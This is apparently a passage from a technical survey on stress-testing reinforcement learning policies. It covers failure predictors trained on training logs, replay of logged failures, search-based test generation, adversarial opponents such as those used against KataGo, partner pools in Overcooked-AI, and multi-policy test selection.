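Uesato and colleagues tested five policies on each of two simulated tasks, driving in the car-racing simulator TORCS and the humanoid task described earlier. In TORCS, a starting condition is the shape of a track, and a failure is any collision with a wall. Both sets of policies were already fairly reliable. For example, training on tracks with sharper turns had cut the driving failure rate about twentyfold. For the humanoid, the researchers tested the checkpoint from each run that they estimated to be most reliable, rather than the last one.

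| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to a first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median episodes to a first failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to a first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to a first failure, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes, plus 5 to train it | 6 minutes, plus 70 to train it |
| Episodes for a failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
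| Episodes for a failure rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The results were consistent across the five policies, with the predictor needing 3 to 11 episodes in driving and 19 to 56 on the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing in driving and 61 times faster on the humanoid. These figures exclude the time spent producing the log, because it was a by-product of training.

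For the failure rate, the table gives the number of episodes at which 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of three of the true value. The researchers measured the true values by running 5 million random episodes in driving and 20 million on the humanoid. The savings, about 14-fold in driving and 34-fold on the humanoid, are much smaller than for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the failure rate has to cover every kind of condition in which the policy fails, while a search can keep returning to the most dangerous ones.

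The last experiment used the predictor-based estimates to choose among the 50 humanoid checkpoints from the first section, 36 of which never fell in random testing. Dividing 500,000 random episodes equally would give each checkpoint 10,000, and a checkpoint that falls once in 100,000 episodes would have a 90% chance of not falling in any of them. The predictor-based estimates quickly eliminated the weak checkpoints and led to a choice more than three times as reliable as the one from random testing.

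To check the choices, the researchers ran 160,000 random episodes for each checkpoint, 8 million in total. Two checkpoints never fell, and the comparison treats them as falling once in 160,000 episodes, so the true advantage may be larger.

### Replaying the failures from training

A simpler use of the log, which needs no predictor, is to run the policy under test from every condition that led to a failure during training. Uesato and colleagues started with the failures that occurred under the least exploration noise, taking the most recent of those first, because these failures are the most likely to reflect a weakness the policy still has.

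On the humanoid, replay found a fall after a median of 10,000 episodes, which is 11 times faster than random testing but about 300 times slower than the predictor. It found no falls for one of the five policies, which had learned to handle the logged conditions but still fell from others. Replay also found no failures in driving. Most of the logged failures came from the harder training tracks. Fewer than 20 of the failed tracks could occur in the ordinary distribution, and the policies passed all of those.

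In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) compared replay with their own search method, Indago, on three tasks: parking a car among other parked cars, keeping a walking humanoid upright, and driving a small car along a track in the DonkeyCar simulator. Each method proposed 100 test cases. In Parking, replay found 31 failures and the best version of Indago found 27. In DonkeyCar, replay found 13 and Indago found 42. Replay also did worse on Humanoid.

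They then trained new policies on easier conditions, which left only 17 failures in the Parking log and 13 in the DonkeyCar log. Here, replay found on average one failure in Parking, one in Humanoid and two in DonkeyCar, little better than random testing. Replay therefore works best when training was hard enough to leave many recent failures in the log and easy conditions did not dominate it.

A finished policy may also pass under conditions logged as failures. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran finished policies on thousands of logged conditions from the same three tasks. In Parking, the finished policy passed about 60% of the conditions recorded as failures (71) and failed 20 recorded as passes, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

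On Humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. These nearly equal numbers suggest that much of the difference was due to chance, since each condition was run only once and this simulator's results vary between runs. In Parking, the imbalance between the two kinds of change fits a policy that had improved since the log entry.

Replay is still worth doing first because it takes few resources. The tester can use the results to correct the outcomes in the log before training a predictor. But if the policy passes every replayed condition, the tester has learned little about conditions outside the log.

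### What the predictor can miss

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough when the new policy's failures look nothing like those of earlier checkpoints. For example, the policy might adopt a faster gait late in training and fall in conditions it handled easily with the old one.

The predictor can also underestimate the danger of some conditions. In the worked example, suppose it rates half of the hazardous conditions correctly but gives the other half a failure probability of 0.0001, as if they were safe. The misjudged half would cause only one failure in about 21,900 test episodes. A test of 5,000 episodes would have an 80% chance of containing none of these failures, in which case its estimate would average about half the true failure rate. If one did occur, its weight would be 100 instead of 5, and it would by itself push the estimate to more than twice the true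 rate.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimates would have varied far more if the predictor had badly underestimated the probability of some kind of failure. This argument is convincing for their experiments because they could check the estimates against millions of random episodes. A tester who runs one evaluation can't make that check, and a low estimate may look stable only because the missed failures haven't occurred yet.

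They give two reasons why underestimates may be uncommon. The predictor learns from weaker checkpoints, so it tends to overestimate failure, and the humanoid model gives higher failure probabilities to unfamiliar conditions. The tendency to overestimate helps only if it extends to the conditions that matter. As shown above, multiplying every prediction by the same factor leaves the test unchanged.

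As a safeguard, they suggest running random testing in parallel for the same number of episodes. If random testing finds several failures, the tester uses its estimate, and otherwise uses the predictor's. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It protects the tester from a useless predictor when failures are fairly common, but not from one that misses a group of rare failures. In the example, 5,000 random episodes would contain no failures 61% of the time.

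*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) independently tested the method on a simulated car that has to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. The car's speed varied, as did the size, position and friction of a patch on the road. Over ten searches, the predictor needed an average of 24 episodes to find a failure, while random testing needed 30,298, about twice the 15,000 used for training.

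However, they found that the predictor's quality varied widely between training runs. Policies did not improve steadily, so failures from earlier in a run were sometimes a poor guide to the final policy's failures. Limiting how much each update could change the policy helped only slightly.

As an alternative, they fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the logged failures and drew new test conditions from it. This took an average of six episodes to find each failure. Testers can also add failures from other sources, such as accident records or expert knowledge. But this method concentrates the test around known failures even more than the predictor does, so it may keep finding the same weakness.

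Some of the failures may also have been unavoidable. In a simpler version of the task, where only the speed varied, random testing took an average of 10,738 episodes to find a failure. If the car crashed only at the highest speeds, that rate would mean it crashed above about 79 miles per hour. Stopping within 100 metres from that speed requires a deceleration of about 6.2 metres per second squared, which is hard braking even on a good road.

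### Searching for conditions instead of drawing them

Uesato and colleagues choose only among randomly drawn conditions. Biagiola and Tonella designed Indago to change conditions step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. It can start from logged failures. Indago calculates which feature of the condition, such as the car's starting direction, most influences the prediction, and changes that feature in the direction that makes failure more likely. It checks that the changed condition is still valid and runs the policy only at the end of the search.

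Biagiola and Tonella compared two search methods. Hill climbing repeatedly changes one condition and keeps the best version. A genetic algorithm maintains a group of conditions and combines parts of the best ones. The table gives the average number of failures among 100 proposed conditions.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choosing the worst predicted of many random draws | 13 | 1 | 5 |
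| Indago, hill climbing from logged failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm from logged failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Uesato and colleagues' method of choosing among random draws barely helped on Humanoid. One likely reason is that Biagiola and Tonella had a log of only about 7,000 training episodes for this task, while Uesato and colleagues used 200,000. Biagiola and Tonella also defined failure more strictly, counting a condition on Humanoid and in DonkeyCar only if the policy failed from it in more than half of ten runs.

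The predictors were inaccurate. When the Parking predictor classified a condition as a failure, it was right 24% of the time, and it identified only 17% of the failures in the held-out data. The search still worked because it needs only a rough indication of which changes make a condition harder.

Finding more failures does not always mean finding more weaknesses. Biagiola and Tonella grouped failures by the path the car took and measured how evenly they were spread over the groups, from 0% (all in one group) to 100% (evenly spread). In DonkeyCar, the 42 failures found by the genetic algorithm scored 13%, while the 11 found by hill climbing scored 87%. They therefore recommend hill climbing unless only the number of failures matters.

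When logs contain few failures, the predictor can be trained on how close each episode came to failing instead of on pass or fail. In DonkeyCar, for example, this measure was the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track. With the policies trained on easier conditions, the change raised the number of failures found from 3 to 12 on Humanoid and from 3 to 10 in DonkeyCar, but made no difference in Parking. Logging such a measure during training takes little effort and lets the predictor learn from near misses.

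Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, made variety a goal of the search. Their version of Indago, Indago-Nexus, looks for conditions that have a high predicted chance of failure and differ from those it has already chosen. Across several settings, it found up to 83% more distinct failures than Indago's genetic algorithm in DonkeyCar and up to 40% more in Parking. Hill climbing, which had produced much more varied failures than the genetic algorithm in the original experiments, would have been a stronger baseline.

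### Predicting the whole episode

The predictors above estimate the chance of failure directly from a starting condition. In *DreamTest*, Xu and colleagues instead train a world model, which predicts step by step what the policy will do and how the environment will respond. The model learns from the observations and actions recorded at each step of training. To score a new condition, it simulates several episodes from that condition and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. The tester then runs only the conditions most likely to fail in the real simulator.

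Xu and colleagues gave every method 50 simulator runs and counted only failures from conditions that did not match a logged failure. The predictors in this table are averages of ten models.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional neural-network predictor, choosing among 3,000 random draws | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| Best combination of a conventional predictor and a search method | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
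| World model, choosing among 3,000 random draws | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| World model with its best search method | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

Random testing found fewer than one new failure in Parking and DonkeyCar and at most four in Humanoid. The world model's advantage over the best conventional combination was statistically significant in Parking and DonkeyCar but not in Humanoid.

The world model helps most when failure depends on what happens during the episode. When Xu and colleagues used the same trained model but skipped the simulated episodes, its score for ranking conditions (1 is perfect) fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar, but only from 0.210 to 0.205 in Humanoid. In Humanoid, the starting pose largely determines whether the robot will fall, so a conventional predictor does almost as well.

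Even the better rankings are far from perfect. On Parking conditions that Xu and colleagues reran with the finished policy, the world model scored 0.120 and the best conventional predictor scored 0.061. A random ranking would score about 0.014.

Counting only new failures would also lower some earlier totals. In DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm guided by the world model found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of logged failures. Indago's genetic algorithm also starts from logged failures, so some of its 42 failures in DonkeyCar may have been copies too. A tester who wants new failures should remove these copies before running the simulator, since replaying the logged failures would find them without any search.

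Training one world model took about 20 minutes for Parking and Humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar, compared with less than ten minutes for a conventional predictor. Training ten models to average takes ten times as long. The extra time is worthwhile when each run uses a physical robot or a slow simulator, but not when the tester could run thousands of episodes in that time.

### Reusing a search when failures depend on events during the run

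Uesato and colleagues' predictor covers only conditions the tester can set before the episode starts. Some failures depend on a sequence of later events, such as a pedestrian stopping and then stepping forward just as a car approaches. A tester can search for such sequences by training a second policy, called an adversary, that chooses a disturbance at every step and receives a reward when the system fails. Training an adversary takes many simulated episodes, and testers usually train a new one for each new version of the system.

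Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, reused earlier adversaries instead. Each adversary is a network that estimates the future reward of every possible disturbance in a given state. Their method combines the estimates of the earlier networks with those of a new one:

Q(s) = w₀(s) Q₀(s) + w₁(s) Q₁(s) + … + wₖ(s) Qₖ(s)

Here s is the current state, Q₀ is the new network and Q₁ to Qₖ are the adversaries for k earlier versions. The weights w add up to one and depend on the state, so an old adversary can have a large influence where its experience still applies and almost none elsewhere. If none of the old adversaries is useful, the method can rely on the new network. This way of combining networks already existed as A2T (attend, adapt and transfer).

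Corso and Kochenderfer added an adjustable transformation before and after each old network. Suppose the old car had a blind spot on the left and the new one has a blind spot on the right. The old adversary's strategy fails if copied directly, but its mirror image may work. The transformations let the method learn such correspondences.

The experiments covered four sequences of systems. Two used a gridworld, a small board on which the system tries to reach a goal while an adversary tries to collide with it. The other two used a simulated car that follows fixed driving rules and has a blind spot, and the adversary controls a pedestrian.

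| Sequence | How the systems differ | Training steps to match an adversary trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, improving system | Ten checkpoints from one training run | Up to 50% fewer on some versions with A2T |
| Gridworld, different systems | Different walls and goals, with an optimal policy for each | More with A2T; up to 50% fewer with the transformations |
| Driving, improving system | Blind spot shrinks from 30° to 6° over ten versions | More than ten times fewer in some cases with A2T |
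| Driving, different systems | Nine cars with blind spots of different directions and widths | Fewer with the transformations than with A2T on many of the cars |

In all four sequences, reusing earlier adversaries also gave a better start before any new training, and the A2T methods often ended with a better adversary than training from scratch. Retraining only the last layer of the most recent network also started well, but in three of the four sequences it ended with a worse adversary than training from scratch. This result doesn't rule out retraining the whole network.

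The tenfold saving probably overstates what a tester can expect from successive versions of a learned policy. It came from a sequence in which the blind spot always pointed in the same direction and only became narrower, so most failures of a later version were also failures of the earlier ones. A retrained policy can lose old failures and gain new ones, as the reruns of the Parking log showed. The step counts also leave out the steps used to train the earlier adversaries. That is reasonable for a team that had to test the earlier versions anyway, but not for one that would train those adversaries only to help test the new policy.

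## Using trained agents as opponents and partners

The adversaries in the previous section exist only to make a system fail. In tasks with several agents, such as games or driving in traffic, ordinary trained policies can also create difficult situations by playing the other roles in their own way. A policy that has encountered only one style of opponent or partner may fail with another.

### Building and reading the table of results

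1. Freeze the pool, so that no policy learns during the test.
2. Pair the policy under test with each pool member and run the same number of episodes per pairing. If the roles differ, such as attacker and defender, test every role that the policy has to fill.
3. Record the win rate or average reward in a table with one row per pool member.
4. Pair the pool members with each other in the same way, to see how strong each one is in general.
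5. Read the worst rows as well as the average, and rerun the worst pairings with new episodes.

Suppose a team wants to replace the old policy for a two-player game with a new one. It runs each policy for 100 episodes against the same five opponents and records how often the policy wins.

| Opponent | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 94% |
| B | 78% | 91% |
| C | 81% | 96% |
| D | 76% | 89% |
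| E | 75% | 30% |
| Average | 78% | 80% |

The new policy scores two points higher on average, but that gain is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The new policy also loses most of its games against E, which the old policy usually beat. That 45-point drop is about seven times its standard error.

The average also depends on which opponents are in the pool. If the team added five near-copies of A, the new policy's average would rise to about 87% even if the policy didn't change. A later section explains how to weight opponents to avoid this.

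The worst row needs a second run because picking the lowest of many noisy results exaggerates the weakness. If a policy's true win rate is 80% against each of 20 opponents, and the tester runs 50 episodes per opponent, the lowest measured win rate will average about 69%.

When the new policy loses to pool member E, the games between pool members help explain why. If E beats nearly everyone, the new policy has lost to a strong opponent. If the others beat E easily, the new policy has a specific weakness that E's style exposes. In a cooperative task, either partner could cause a low score, so the tester should check that the pool member does well with at least one other policy.

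### Swapping adversaries between seeds

Some training methods produce opponents as a by-product. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots together with an adversary that disturbs their movements. At each step, the robot's policy chooses actions between −1 and 1, and the adversary adds up to 0.25 in either direction. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's.

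They then paired each robot policy with adversaries from runs with other seeds, using 20 trials per pairing. Policies that had trained with one adversary scored well against that adversary but far worse against one from any other seed. The reward at the end of training did not reveal this problem, because it was measured against the adversary each policy had trained with.

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It may then fall when the wind comes from the south or when there is no wind.

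Policies trained with three adversaries, one picked at random for each run, generally did well against adversaries from other seeds. However, each result is an average over the three adversaries from one seed, so it could hide a bad pairing, like the average in the example above.

Another possibility is that the three adversaries were weaker because each got less training. Vinitsky and colleagues argue against this, citing separate tests with changed friction. On Hopper, the average reward was 472 for policies trained without an adversary, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. Results on the other two robots support the argument less, since the reward rose only from 5,664 with one adversary to 6,046 with three on Half-Cheetah, and from 3,206 to 3,272 on Ant.

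A team that already trains with adversaries can run this swap test without further training. With ten seeds, the full table has 100 pairings, so running 20 trials per pairing takes 2,000 runs.

### Unfamiliar partners

Cooperative policies often train by self-play, in which a policy plays with copies of itself. They can come to depend on habits that their copies share. Researchers often study this in Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points.

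In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared self-play policies from different seeds in several kitchens. Five policies had trained with a small bonus for varying their actions, and five with a bonus five times as large. Each pairing played 1,000 games.

In two simple kitchens, policies trained with the same bonus often settled on the same strategy and worked well together. But in one of these kitchens, where the cooks must pass each other ingredients, the two groups of policies could not work together. A pool built from only one group would not have revealed this failure, however many seeds it contained. In two more complicated kitchens, self-play policies scored very low with partners trained from other seeds. Changing the seed can therefore be enough when a task has many solutions, but a pool for a simple task may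 also need different training settings.

Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, applies the same idea to a wide range of multi-agent games. Each of its more than 80 test scenarios combines a game with a background population, which is a set of trained policies that fill some of the roles. The policies under test have not trained with these background policies. They are in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others. The score counts only the reward of the policies under test. A fixed background population lets different teams compare their results, provided nobody trains with it.

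### Hand-written tests for situations that partners rarely create

A varied set of partners may still never put a policy in some situations that matter. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, therefore wrote a test suite for Overcooked-AI by hand. It covers ten kinds of situation in three groups:

- State tests start the game in an unusual state, such as with a finished soup on the counter or the wrong object in the policy's hands.
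- Partner tests require the policy to adjust to its partner, for example by moving out of the way of a partner who is carrying a soup.
- Memory tests use a partner who stands still or acts randomly. The policy can only discover this by watching the partner for a while, and should then take over the partner's work.

Each test has a time limit and a result that any sensible player could achieve. Knott and colleagues varied details such as the positions of the players and objects, because a trained policy's behaviour can change with details that shouldn't matter. They ran each test 50 times. To check that the tests were reasonable, they ran a hand-designed planning program on them, which passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. None of the policies they trained with reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

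They compared these scores with the average reward each policy earned with 20 validation partners. Ten of these partners imitated recorded human games, and the other ten were versions of the planning program with human-like limitations such as pauses and mistakes.

| | Best imitation of human players | Planning program fitted to human play |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward with the validation partners | 71.8 | 77.7 |
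| State tests passed | 21% | 81% |
| Partner tests passed | 45% | 74% |
| Memory tests passed | 29% | 53% |

The rewards differ by only 8%, while the planning program passes nearly four times as many state tests.

The two measures also gave different results for training methods. Starting training games from states in recorded human games generally improved the test scores, but it left the average reward unchanged or reduced it, depending on the training partner. Compared with training with imitators alone, training with a mixture of imitators and planning programs raised the average reward but not the test scores. The whole gain came from one of the four kitchens. Knott and colleagues think the measures differed here because the validation partners were the same kind of mixture. A pool of validation partners that resembles a policy's training partners can thus make the policy look better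 than it is.

The two measures did agree in some comparisons. For example, training with 20 imitators instead of one improved both. The suite also covers only situations that its designers thought of and that have one clearly correct response, so a high score would not show that a policy is robust.

Adding a motionless partner and one that acts randomly to the pool takes almost no work compared with writing a whole test suite. Partners who stop responding are common in real use, and a pool of competent policies is unlikely to include one.

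### Training an opponent against the policy

All of these tests depend on someone having already trained or imagined the right opponent. The alternative is to train an opponent to beat the policy under test, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did in *Adversarial Policies* for four two-player games between simulated robots.

The policies under test came from earlier research, where they had trained against older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each policy and treated it as part of the environment, so the adversary was the only learner and the task became an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. It could observe the other robot's behaviour but had no access to its network.

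In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary trained blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner by always showing the runner a typical starting position instead. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversary, although hiding the ordinary blocker's position made the runner worse. The adversary had therefore won by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically interfering with it.

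Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to produce these failures. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game and in both versions of sumo wrestling, but 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout. Such opponents are worth running first because they need no training and can expose a serious weakness.

A trained adversary is not always the hardest opponent. In sumo between humanoid robots, the adversary loses if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One of the three policies under test fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won. A tester who used only the adversary would have underestimated how often these two policies can lose.

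Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each policy and reported the best. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the policy it attacked, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. Together, the five trained for 100 million steps, between 7% and 15% of the number used to train the policy.

### Adversaries against strong Go programs

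The robots in these experiments were far from perfect players, so a stronger policy might have been harder to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and it plays better when it searches more positions.

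"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" trained adversaries against early checkpoints of the Go program KataGo and then against later ones, because a new adversary would lose nearly every game against the final version and learn little. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

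The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they trained a new adversary against this protected version, it learned to exploit a different weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is often 99% until just before the capture.

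This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough to beat the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet human amateurs beat both adversaries. A pool of ordinary opponents would probably not have revealed the weakness, since Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it.

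Finding this second weakness required much more computation than the first, about 14% of what KataGo's training had used.

They also tested the second adversary, at different stages of its training, against several KataGo checkpoints with the passing rule. The versions that beat the final network also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. A version that had learned to beat that early checkpoint did poorly against both later networks. An adversary trained against an old checkpoint can therefore miss the weaknesses of a new policy, even when the checkpoint and the policy come from the same training run.

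The adversary also did poorly against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to beat Leela Zero. He also won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The other programs therefore shared the weakness, although the adversary rarely exploited it. One likely reason is that the adversary plans its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs reply differently. A low win rate against a new policy does not prove that the weakness is gone, so it helps to study how the adversary wins and try the same strategy in another way.

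### Reusing adversaries on later versions

Corso and Kochenderfer used old adversaries to train new ones faster. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) applied old adversaries to changed systems without further training.

An adversary can be reused because it chooses each move according to the current state, so it can adjust if the starting position or the system's speed changes. A recorded sequence of moves that once led to a failure will often stop working after such a change.

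Qin and colleagues also restrict what the adversary may do. In one driving test, the adversary controls the car in front and tries to make the car behind crash into it. The adversary must keep moving forward and obey the speed limit, and it receives a reward for causing a failure only if it followed these rules. Without them, it could cause crashes that no driver could avoid.

They tested reuse on a small board where the adversary chases a system that flees by a fixed rule. The adversary trained on a 4 × 4 board against a system that moves two squares at a time. They then changed either the system's speed or the board size and counted the starting positions from which the adversary caught the system.

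| Test condition | Trained adversary | Random adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 67.9% | 2.9% |
| System moves one square at a time | 67.9% | 7.1% |
| System moves four squares at a time | 72.5% | 2.9% |
| 5 × 5 board | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 × 10 board | 9.3% | 0.3% |

The adversary performed well when speeds changed or the board was slightly larger, but much less well on the 10 × 10 board. Part of that drop may be unavoidable, since the adversary has to catch the system within a time limit. The study does not report results for an adversary trained on the large board, which would have shown how much worse the reused adversary did.

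Qin and colleagues also prove that an adversary that makes an old system break a rule will make a new one break it too, if the difference between the systems is smaller than the margin by which the old one failed. Suppose an adversary makes a car come one metre closer to another than the rule allows. If the new car's response to the same actions never changes any quantity in the rule by more than half a metre, the new car must also break the rule.

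This condition is useful for small adjustments to a conventional controller. It is unlikely to hold for a retrained neural network, because a single different action can change the rest of the episode. Qin and colleagues tested only systems that followed hand-written rules, and in the driving tests they varied only the starting conditions and kept the car's controller the same.

Retraining a policy against an adversary that beats it may not protect it from new adversaries. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a runner this way, the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. A new adversary then beat the retrained runner, by tripping it, at least as often as the first had beaten the original. The new adversary also beat the original runner, so a tester should keep adversaries from every version.

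KataGo's developers tried a similar defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an opponent was carrying out the ring strategy. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that examined 32 positions per move. It was then trained further, with about half as much computation as its original training had taken. Still using a form of the ring strategy, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even when the network examined 4,096 positions per move.

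Old adversaries work well as a quick check for known weaknesses. If one still wins, the tester has found a failure without any training. If it loses, the tester can then continue training it against the new policy, which may take less compute than training an adversary from scratch.

### Finding difficult partners without sabotage

This kind of adversary doesn't work in cooperative tasks, because an agent rewarded for lowering its partner's score won't cooperate. In Overcooked-AI, it can stand where the cooks deliver the soup. No partner could then earn any points, so testers learn nothing about the policy from the failure.

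Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the difficult partner to be rational, meaning that it must be the best possible teammate for at least one policy. Suppose the policy under test and an adversary control two robots that meet in a corridor. They earn one point if the robots take different walls, north and south, and none if both take the same wall. The adversary can also block the corridor, which loses them a point. If the policy under test always takes the north wall, an ordinary adversary will block the corridor. A rational adversary cannot, because blocking is never the best choice, but it can take the north wall, which is the best choice with a partner who takes the south wall. The policy under test then scores zero, which reveals a real weakness, since a policy that chose each wall half the time would average half a point with any rational partner.

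The method, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces this requirement with a third policy called the manipulator:

1. The adversary practises with the manipulator and learns to earn as much shared reward with it as possible.
2. The adversary then plays with the policy under test.
3. The manipulator changes its own behaviour so that the adversary's next round of practice will lead to a lower score with the policy under test.
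4. After many repetitions, the tester discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary.

The adversary therefore learns mainly to cooperate, but with a teammate whose habits conflict with those of the policy under test. The manipulator's update must account for how the adversary will learn, so it takes more computation than an ordinary training step.

Taken literally, the requirement allows sabotage. If a teammate makes it impossible to earn any reward, all behaviours are equally good with that teammate, so sabotage counts as a best choice. The training method discourages this by also giving the adversary a small reward for doing well with the policy under test.

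In a small Overcooked-AI kitchen, the method found a partner that reduced a self-play policy's score from 240 to 4.6. The policy under test always moved around the kitchen clockwise, and the partner moved anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. A human partner could easily have the habit of moving anticlockwise too.

One search for a bad partner may not be enough. Lauffer and colleagues also tested a game in which two agents earn points by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. A self-play policy scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 with the partner the method trained to lower its score. A second version of the method, which searched for partners that do well with another policy but badly with the one under test, reduced the score to 0.16.

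The same approach can produce a pool of varied partners. Earlier methods reward policies for doing well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, which also leads to sabotage. In the small kitchen, one such method produced policies that scored 240 with their own copies but 1.25 with each other, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser whenever they had an unfamiliar partner. With Rational Policy Gradient, the policies scored 240 in both cases. A low score between two pool members is therefore not enough to show that they differ in useful ways, so a tester should watch some of their games.

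However, the policies from this version of the method may be too adaptable for testing. In the kitchen where the cooks pass ingredients, they worked well with almost any partner when they received the onions. That makes them good teammates, but it could hide the weaknesses of a policy that cannot adapt.

### When to use a pool, a trained adversary or both

| Kind of opponent or partner | Extra training for each new policy | What it is best at finding | What it can miss |
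|---|---|---|---|
| Policies from other training runs | None | Failures with competent players who have different habits | Weaknesses that no ordinary style of play exposes |
| Motionless or random players | None | Failures when another player stops responding or behaves oddly | Weaknesses that take skill to exploit |
| Adversaries from earlier versions | None | Known weaknesses that retraining did not remove | New weaknesses, and old ones that now need a different approach |
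| A new adversary | 20 million steps per attempt for the robots, and from 0.13% to 14% of the original training computation for KataGo | Weaknesses specific to the policy under test | Weaknesses that its training happens not to find |

Testing a policy against existing opponents takes far fewer steps than training new adversaries. If an episode lasts 500 steps, running the policy against 20 existing opponents for 100 episodes each takes one million steps. Training five adversaries, as Gleave and colleagues did, takes 100 million. It therefore makes sense to run every existing opponent first. If the policy fails badly, the team can fix it before training a new adversary. The team would probably have to retrain any adversary it trained before the fix.

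Whether a new adversary is worth training depends on who the policy will meet. If other people can play against the policy many times or run their own copy, they can search for weaknesses as the adversary would, and a test with ordinary opponents will overestimate how safe the policy is. A warehouse robot that only meets other robots from the same company does not face this threat. Testing it with the policies it will work with, and a few partners that stop or malfunction, is more informative.

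An adversary can reveal failures that would otherwise appear only after long use. But an adversary's low win rate is only weak evidence that the policy is safe, because a longer search or a different training method might find an opponent that wins.

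## Selecting cases by how many policies fail them

An adversary trained against one policy may not expose failures in the next, so a team may have to repeat the search for every new version. Most methods for generating test cases have the same limitation because they look for cases that make one particular policy fail. Betten and colleagues instead look for cases that many policies fail, so that a team can build a test once and run it on every later policy. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), takes candidate cases from any generator and uses the pool of policies to decide which ones to keep.

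### The procedure

1. Take a candidate test case (a simulator state and its random key).
2. Run every policy in the pool on it and record the runs.
3. Discard the candidate if no policy passes, because success may be impossible.
4. Otherwise, compute the difficulty score, which is the share of the pool that fails.
5. Find the candidate's cell in a grid that sorts cases by how the policies behaved on them.
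6. Put the candidate in the cell if the cell is empty or holds a case with a lower score. Otherwise, discard it.

The cases left in the grid at the end are the test suite.

For a pool of m policies, the difficulty score of a case x is

difficulty(x) = s(x) × [O(x, π₁) + O(x, π₂) + … + O(x, πₘ)] / m

Here O(x, π) is 1 if policy π fails the case and 0 if it passes, and s(x) is 1 if at least one policy passes and 0 if none does. With five policies, a case scores 3/5 = 0.6 if three of them fail it and 0.8 if four do. If all five fail it, s(x) is 0, so the score is also 0.

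A case that every policy passes also scores 0, so it is worth recording the number of failures next to the score to distinguish these trivial cases from the ones that no policy passed.

Betten and colleagues use a grid with two axes, without which the suite could fill up with slight variations on one hard case. One axis measures how much observations differ between policies during their runs. In Breakout, this value would be low if every policy moved the paddle to the same place and higher if some moved it left and others right. The other measures how confident the policies are, using the entropy of their action probabilities. Entropy is zero when a policy gives all its probability to one action and highest when it gives every action the same probability.

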